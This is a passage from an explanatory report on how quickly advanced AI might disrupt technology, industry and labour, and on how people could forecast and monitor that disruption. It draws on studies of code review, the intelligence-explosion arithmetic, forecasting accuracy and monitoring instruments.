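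*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

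| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

About half of all changes received a human approval with no comment, both before and after.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures could miss slow-growing problems, according to He and colleagues, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

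Evidence from open-source AI projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI involvement. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The gap may therefore reflect the habits of a few prolific people.

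All this code is readable, and someone who needed to understand a particular part usually could. But they may not have done so before something unexpected happens. At Knight, new code turned out to be connected to old code that nobody had thought about for years. A company where nobody has read a third of the recent changes is likely to have more unnoticed connections like this.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

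So far, people have been able to recover from these surprises. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks whether a single discovery could be ruinous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

Bostrom gives the example of nuclear weapons. They are very hard to make, but physicists in the 1930s had no way to know that. Suppose anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would have done it, and governments could not have banned glass, metal and electricity.

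Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a destructive technology. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true.

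Most of his scenarios involve people who choose to do harm, or who each do a little harm for their own benefit, but he also includes technologies with a hidden danger that nobody intends. In his example, the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, American scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. They made this mistake even though they understood most of the physics. People would understand less about an opaque solution, and might use it widely before they knew how dangerous it was.

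One objection to the urn model is that discoveries also provide defences, so the danger of one ball depends on which others people have drawn. David Deutsch argued before Bostrom's paper that civilisations need to create knowledge quickly because they cannot foresee which dangers they will face. The move to new encryption supports his argument, since the replacements existed only because researchers had kept working. Bostrom accepts that new technology can protect people and suggests trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, but this requires knowing which technologies will be protective and which will be dangerous.

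Critics have been harsher about his remedies. Bostrom discusses using near-total surveillance to stop individuals from using a black-ball technology, with everyone wearing a device that constantly records what they do. The philosopher Émile Torres attacks this idea in *Against longtermism* (2021). Bostrom warns that such powers could help a tyrant, and presents them as possibly necessary in a vulnerable world, not as a policy for today. Surveillance would also do little about the dangers in this section, because nobody at Knight or the mutual fund was trying to cause a crash.

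David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) argues that societies may become so complex and interdependent that an ordinary failure can bring down a great deal at once, even without a single terrible invention. Guarding against such an invention requires finding it and keeping it out of use, but people can prepare for fragility without knowing which discovery will cause the trouble. They can keep spare capacity, older methods and ways to disconnect one system from another.

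## How fast and how far could the disruption go?

Spare capacity and older methods give people time to respond, so it matters how quickly the surprises come. Some researchers expect a century's worth of new technology within ten years of AI matching human researchers. Others expect change to take decades, as it did with electricity. Still others think slow change could do as much damage as fast change, because institutions might gradually stop needing people.

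### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. Astronauts would land on the moon in 1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would still think at their usual speed, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

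They believe AI will probably cause a similar compression once it can do as much research as all human researchers combined. Their argument starts from growth rates they estimated in March 2025:

1. The computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year.
2. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Together with the first trend, this is like having over 10 times more computing power for training each year.
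3. Developers could use those gains to make models of the same ability cheaper to run, so the same chips could run about 10 times as many copies.
4. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year, so the number of AI "researchers" could grow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI research effort as growing 600 times faster, or by 2,400% a year. The ratio falls to about 80 when measured by doubling times, since AI research effort would double every two and a half months and human effort every eighteen years.

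These trends may slow, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a conservative case in which training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers. AI research effort then grows fivefold each year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive case, AI also speeds up its own improvement, and effort grows 25-fold each year.

Such self-improvement could slow down. The first photocopier presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next one, but only a little. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's quality. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of this.

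### From research effort to new technology

More research does not produce proportionally more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model to estimate how much it would produce:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4

*S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 68%. The formula divides by *A*^2.4 because people find the easy ideas first. Each time technology doubles, researchers need about nine times as much effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

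To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to grow ten times faster than usual. Effort must immediately rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, and then grow 40% a year to offset the shortage of easy ideas. After ten years, it would be about 620 times its original level. Even the conservative case provides 10 million times the original effort, which in this model yields more than three hundred years of progress.

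The model's weak point is that it treats research as pure thought, when researchers also need laboratories and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, still far below 10 million-fold. But in a footnote they try a model in which extra researchers quickly run out of useful things to do in parallel. In that model, 10 million times more effort raises technological growth to about 20% a year, compared with the 15% needed to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the shortage of easy ideas.

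They also argue that overall progress could be fast even if some fields stood still, because mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance so far. That is true of knowledge, but people's lives might change much less. In three months of 2026, mathematicians saw progress they had expected to take decades, but the Navier–Stokes proof has no immediate practical use.

AI researchers are divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey on whether AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument that it could was about as likely to be right as wrong.

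### Factories that build factories

An *industrial explosion* would follow if robots could do almost all manual work, including building more robots. Today a company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that without that limit, industry could keep doubling until it ran short of natural resources.

If automated factories could build an equal number of new factories in two years, and owners devoted three-quarters of them to doing so, the stock would grow by 75% every two years and double in about two and a half. Robots might multiply faster. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock could replace about five workers earning $50,000 each. With running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in under six months.

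These calculations assume robots that nobody can buy yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. The factory example also leaves out permits, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry, which would pressure other countries to do the same.

They end their list of possible challenges with "unknown unknowns": technologies nobody has imagined, which might be most of them, and new ideas, which are even harder to predict. An opaque solution could remain partly in this category even after people start using it.

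### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. A new method first has to become a useful product. People then have to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. Each stage limits how fast the economy can change.

Electricity is a historical example of slow disruption. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little productivity from electricity. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

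Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such errors are harder to catch in complex models, which makes people slower to adopt them.

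Learning from the world takes time too. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them crash millions of times. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies limit how many they allow.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that gradual early effects do not make a technology normal. The first years of a very unusual technology might look much like the first years of electricity.

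The encryption weaknesses suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply much less to discoveries that undermine existing systems than to solutions that people must build and adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks come mainly from people deploying AI, so the speed of research matters less. But a new attack on a widely used encryption method threatens everyone who relies on it, including people who have never used AI, and nobody has to redesign a factory before the threat exists.

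### Losing influence without a crisis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their institutions without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. They think governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers, whose wages pay for most of what companies sell. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

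If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose the leverage they have as workers and taxpayers. A government that raised most of its money from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Those companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. A firm that kept people in charge out of principle might lose business to one that did not.

Opaque solutions would make the disruption harder to resist, because voters and customers influence institutions by noticing what they do and objecting. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy too fast and complex for people to regulate, where they live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed by systems they can't understand or influence. They also describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but no longer decide what most of the economy is for.

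People still have votes and property rights, and could use them to tax AI and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but doubt that people would keep enough political power to do it for long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is questionable because companies need stable governments, power grids and customers to keep building better systems. If those institutions decayed, AI progress might slow too.

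### What businesses report so far

Survey results from November 2025 suggested that AI adoption by American businesses was levelling off, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. Adoption has risen since. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks whether they use AI in any business function, so the old and new figures are not comparable.

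On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates averages over six surveys. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October. (Since 19 October the survey has used the term "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, which may confuse some of the businesses answering it.)

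Firms' plans have predicted their AI use fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20–23% expected to be using AI within six months, slightly less than the share that did by October.

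Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because surveys ask different people different questions. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, but finds that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

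Most businesses that use AI still use it lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses Census data from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms reported job cuts because of it. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives predicted that over the next three years, AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

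*The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found a similar gap between use and results. About 88% of the organisations surveyed used AI in at least one business function, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit.

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than any claim that a more capable model quickly transforms the economy. They are weaker evidence about the future, because new technology often lowers productivity at first, while firms spend time and money learning to use it. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* cites MIT research that found this pattern with AI in manufacturing. The explosion MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would also start only once AI matches human researchers, so weak profits before then do not refute it.

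### Are young workers losing out?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen since late 2022. Employment among experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. One possible reason is that AI can replace what graduates learn from textbooks more easily than what people learn on the job.

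Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply from 2022 and that technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, both of which would also have hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by comparing workers within the same firm, and the gap remained.

Studies of whole economies have found much smaller effects. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to government records and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Yale's Budget Lab reported the same year that the mix of American jobs was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

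Both sets of results could be right. Young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose many jobs without changing the national figures much. The Stanford result is worth taking seriously as an early sign, though it does not show that AI caused the whole gap.

### How much faster could a new drug arrive?

A superhuman designer would speed up some parts of an industry far more than others. The example below is a company developing a drug for a chronic disease, with invented but realistic durations.

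| Step | Today | With a superhuman designer | What limits further gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a molecule | 4 years | 1 month | Very little |
| Test it on cells and animals | 1.5 years | 1 year | Some harms appear only after months of doses |
| Early trials in people | 3 years | 2 years | Doctors have to raise doses carefully |
| Large trial | 3 years | 2.5 years | Patients must enrol, then be followed for a year or more |
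| Regulator's review | 1 year | 6 months | Experts have to examine the data and meet |
| **Total** | **12.5 years** | **About 6 years** | |

The designer does four years' work in a month, but the drug arrives only about twice as fast. Making the designer another thousand times faster would save less than one more month.

The company also needs a factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a high-tech plant takes one to three years to build, excluding permit delays. The company could build it during the large trial, but would waste the money if the trial failed.

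Better design could help more by reducing failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If half of all drugs entering trials succeeded, the same number of candidates would yield five times as many drugs. More candidates would also reach the large trials, so hospitals would need more staff and volunteers. Doctors would also have more drug combinations to worry about, since five times as many drugs form about 25 times as many pairs.

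The slow steps can be shortened to some extent. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid for factories before the trial results were in, and infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly. Even so, a key regulatory meeting on Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

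AI might replace some experiments with simulations, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hope. This is most plausible where scientists already understand the biology well. If a drug works by an unknown mechanism, scientists can't be confident that the simulation includes that mechanism, so regulators would have good reason to insist on trials.

By contrast, people can use a better algorithm as soon as they download it. With superhuman designers, software and mathematics could therefore change within days, while medicine, power stations and buildings took years to change.

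### Who gains and who loses?

An experienced chemist is valuable partly because she can explain why one molecule is likely to work and another is not. If a machine's designs work better than hers and nobody can explain them, a company has less reason to pay for her judgement. Some of the money saved would go to customers through lower prices. Much of the rest would probably go to whoever controls the steps that remain slow, such as hospitals that can run trials or firms that already have factories and permits.

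Small manufacturers might benefit, because a firm with a good factory but no research laboratory could buy a design that previously only a large rival could have developed. A region whose economy depends on design expertise could suffer, even if its engineers are as skilled as ever.

Companies that own the most capable AI systems would be in a strong position, especially if they alone could adapt or repair the designs. A manufacturer can hire another engineer to fix an ordinary design, but if engineers don't understand the design, it may have to return to the same supplier and accept the price. Patents would not solve this, because patent law generally requires inventors to explain how to make and use an invention but not why it works.

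Workers might move into other roles. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and monitoring the results, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to supervising machines. A chemist could still choose which side effects to test a drug for and decide when a trial should stop. She would need to know the field well, even if she couldn't explain how the drug works.

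She learned the field by doing junior work that AI may now do more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people and firms may stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, even before the machines have them. Fewer people would then be able to question the machines' answers, which would give everyone more reason to rely on them. A company that stops hiring junior chemists saves money immediately but may not notice a shortage of senior ones for fifteen years.

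## Can the disruption be anticipated and monitored?

New technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. Collingridge (1980) described this problem in *The social control of technology*, and people who study technology policy still use his account. Early on, a government or company can change course cheaply but can't tell what will go wrong. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, suppliers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

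The harm from a solution can go unnoticed until it is widely used, as happened with CFCs, once the standard gases in refrigerators. Chemists developed them in 1928 to replace poisonous coolants, and nobody had a reason to ask what they would do in the upper atmosphere. In 1974 two researchers warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. By then the gases were in refrigerators and spray cans around the world, and governments took until 2010 to end nearly all production.

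Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that they could reverse or correct later, rather than try harder to predict. He also studied what makes mature technologies hard to change, such as long lead times and large scale.

According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Roughly, it assumes that a technology has an early stage and a late one, that people learn about its effects as time passes, and that somebody can change course. Opaque solutions weaken all three assumptions. People can download a new algorithm on the day of its release, so the early stage may be very short. They may see that something is going wrong without learning why. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within hours of each other, so one company might not delay a discovery much by holding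 it back.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that timing is only part of the tension between knowledge and control. It cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who put more emphasis on uncertainty. They studied fisheries, where stocks vary so much from year to year that people may not detect overfishing until it is severe. Ordinary variation can similarly hide the first signs of harm from AI.

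### How well have people forecast AI's abilities?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 people estimated the probabilities of future events. Some were specialists and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record in earlier tournaments. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three others about *benchmarks* (standard sets of test problems), specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

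Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI specialists and superforecasters, and the specialists have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved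 five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

A second example comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In April 2026 the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the median expert in a survey expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

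Another group forecast more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 survey respondents, many of them early in AI careers, who predicted how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most expected it to advance quickly.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
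| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The mathematics forecast is slightly less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score to 24% by around the time of the survey. Still, the respondents correctly predicted very large gains a year ahead.

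Forecasts over longer periods are less stable. In the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, revised his estimate of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the job. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A government also cannot simply rely on the forecasters with the best records, because people's short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks.

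### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Forecasters who gave high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Problems. People later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Forecasters who gave low forecasts thought a solution would need deep new concepts that current AI could not supply. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said AI was still very far from contributing anything serious. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*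 (2024) showed a median date of December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof that September.

The experts' 10% for 2027 will probably still score well, because the Forecasting Research Institute counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the Forecasting Research Institute, put the chance for 2027 at 2% for this reason, as he explains in its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. His reading of the rules was excellent forecasting, but a doctoral student who planned around the 2% would have been badly surprised in 2026.

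The survey's other four questions covered AI in scientific papers, sales of AI-discovered drugs, electricity use and the limits of AI systems. None addressed whether mathematicians would be able to understand a prize-winning proof or what would happen to their careers.

### Forecasting the consequences

People can forecast benchmark scores by extrapolating from past ones. Most consequences have no such record, and they depend on the responses of many other people. In the 2025 survey, forecasts were off by a factor of about two for revenue and about three for public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, typical growth assumptions would have produced a forecast that was much too low. Two questions are too few to show that consequences are always harder to forecast than benchmark scores, but few other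 questions about consequences have answers.

Forecasters can also be too optimistic about physical technology. In the 2022 tournament, specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed about 0.01 million.

Most of the more recent forecasts of AI's consequences can't be checked yet. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the chance, by 2050, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. That is a reason to look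 at infrastructure first, but an electricity company can't tell from it which of its systems to worry about.

The median expert on the panel also expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A police force can use a comparison like this, although nobody can check the forecast for a scenario that doesn't happen.

AI systems are starting to make forecasting much cheaper. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems in another contest. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, which could easily be luck. Some claims of equality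 are weaker. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that one of them sets new AI systems against human forecasts collected in 2024. (Good Judgment runs tournaments and certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer.)

Planners mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as how much more likely a blackout would be if every power company adopted the same control program. About a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and specialists think they still trail the best human forecasters. Even an accurate answer might mislead planners, because the companies that adopt the program could be the ones with the oldest equipment, which would have more blackouts anyway.

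### Preparing without a forecast

An industry can start by listing what it depends on. From the late 1980s, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for the US Army called assumption-based planning. Planners write down what has to be true for a plan to work. They pick out the assumptions that might fail during the plan's life and whose failure would wreck it, then choose a warning sign and a fallback for each. A payments company might list the assumptions that digital signatures are hard to forge and that its two fraud-detection suppliers won't both fail on the same day.

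The list also has to record what would happen if an assumption failed. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* describes how engineers built a century of technology on the Navier–Stokes equations without knowing whether the equations always make sense. OpenAI's proof shows that they can break down, but it doesn't change how water flows in a pipe. An aircraft maker that had listed this assumption could have noted that the proof would not be an emergency, because it also tests its designs in wind tunnels and in flight.

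Inventories of assumptions can be expensive. Before 2000, companies and governments searched their computers for a single assumption, that two digits are enough to record a year. Estimates of the worldwide cost, including repairs, run to hundreds of billions of dollars, even though they knew what to look for and when it would fail. The encryption inventories that the NSA ordered in 2026 also concern a known assumption. A general inventory would miss anything that nobody recognises as an assumption. Chip designers, for example, would probably have missed the one behind Spectre. A general inventory would also be useful to an attacker, so its owner would have to protect it.

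Developers can then test which of the listed assumptions an unreleased model can overturn. OpenAI and Anthropic found the undisclosed encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so this can give defenders a head start. But thorough tests may be expensive. If each one cost as much as NPR's estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof, $6–10 million, testing 50 assumptions would cost $300–500 million per model. Most tests should be far cheaper, since few assumptions are as hard to overturn as a Millennium problem is to solve.

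A failed attempt is also only weak evidence that an assumption is safe. In early September, OpenAI had its model attempt all the open Millennium problems and announced no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Less than three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Developers would therefore have to repeat the tests with each new model, and perhaps whenever they found a better way to use an old one.

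Scenario exercises test people by having them act out a crisis. Participants find out who has the authority to shut something down, or whose telephone number is wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments plan for serious and plausible AI scenarios without waiting to agree on how likely they are, as defence planners already do for wars. They add that plans for harder scenarios often help in easier ones. Language models drafted most of this RAND report under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it.

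Exercises mainly take up senior people's time, and fixing the problems they reveal takes further work. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic for three days with about 950 participants. Officials concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one, but by 2020 the government had not acted on all the lessons. Its flu plans also did not prepare it for mass testing and contact tracing. Similarly, a government that rehearses its response to a broken encryption method might still be unprepared for a faulty drug design.

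A stress test estimates whether an organisation would survive a specified shock. Regulators use them on banks, and the result is only as useful as the choice of shock. In early 2022 the US Federal Reserve tested large banks against a deep recession with interest rates near zero. Rates rose quickly instead, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after the rise cut the value of its bonds. The bank was large enough to be tested, but transition rules for growing banks had delayed its first test until 2024.

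The most useful stress test for a solution nobody understands may be to switch it off, which requires no theory of how it might fail. Netflix uses a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build a service that can cope. A hospital couldn't do that to a ward, but it could switch from an unexplained scheduling program to its replacement for one quiet weekend and see what goes wrong. The test would miss harm that takes years to appear, and it wouldn't show what would happen if every hospital switched off the program at once.

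### Monitoring instruments

People can also watch for signs that a disruption is beginning. The table lists the main instruments.

| Instrument | What it measures | Who runs it | How early it could warn | Does it rest on developers' own figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability indexes and benchmarks | How hard or long a task AI can complete | METR, Epoch AI and others | Around a model's release, sometimes before | Partly |
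| Measures of AI-led research | How much of a developer's research AI does | Frontier developers | Before the next model exists | Entirely |
| Usage and labour statistics | Adoption, hiring and employment | Statistical agencies and academics | Months or years after adoption begins | Mostly not |
| Incident reports | Harm or near misses that people notice | Police, regulators and volunteers | After something has gone wrong | Partly |
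| Government testing | Dangerous abilities in chosen fields | Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Weeks or months before release, with access | Partly |

Capability measures are the most public of these, but they become less useful over time. Leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, and sometimes the test questions have leaked into the training data. They recommend that independent bodies keep some questions secret and replace others every month. A test made of problems that nobody has solved may be the most relevant kind for opaque solutions. Epoch AI has one for mathematics, which its *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* mentions. A rising score on that test would show that new results were coming, though not what they would disrupt.

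Developers' own measurements could give the earliest warning, because AI's abilities may jump suddenly as AI systems do more of the research that improves them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans if AI comes to do more than half of AI research. But outsiders can't easily check such a figure, and a company may not want to publish one that could alarm regulators or help a competitor. Developers can also change what they measure. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped rating its models' ability to persuade people, which had been one of its four areas of risk, so people who had forecast the rating couldn't find out whether they were right.

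Official statistics don't have this problem but arrive late. Hiring is likely to change before total employment does, since it is easier for a company to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss someone. People with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2023, and about 7% when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in late 2025. Interest rates and outsourcing also affect that share. Companies tell the Census Bureau whether they use AI, but not whether anyone understands what the AI produces.

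Incident reports depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to its cause. The FBI counts the losses that Americans report from cybercrime, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, but the total does not show how much of the increase was due to AI. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to run, relies largely on news stories. Neither would reveal that a bridge was slowly weakening because of its design. Aviation has a better model, since pilots and air traffic controllers can send NASA confidential reports of near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Companies that use AI may have little reason to report near misses unless a law requires it.

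Government testers can examine a model before its public release, but they generally need the developer's cooperation. They also concentrate on a few dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A list of assumptions from an industry such as electricity would give them something else to test.

The events of 2026 suggest that outside observers may get little warning. OpenAI's model finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem*, and the public heard about it three days later. The disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis were public ten days after the companies' models found the key result. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and recommend tracking many indicators continuously, as some financial traders do. Continuous tracking would not have revealed either result in advance,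 but it could have shown that models were becoming capable of producing such results.

### Warning signs for opaque solutions

None of these instruments measures opacity itself. The following signs would come closer, and most would be new.

| Warning sign | What a rise would mean | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|---|
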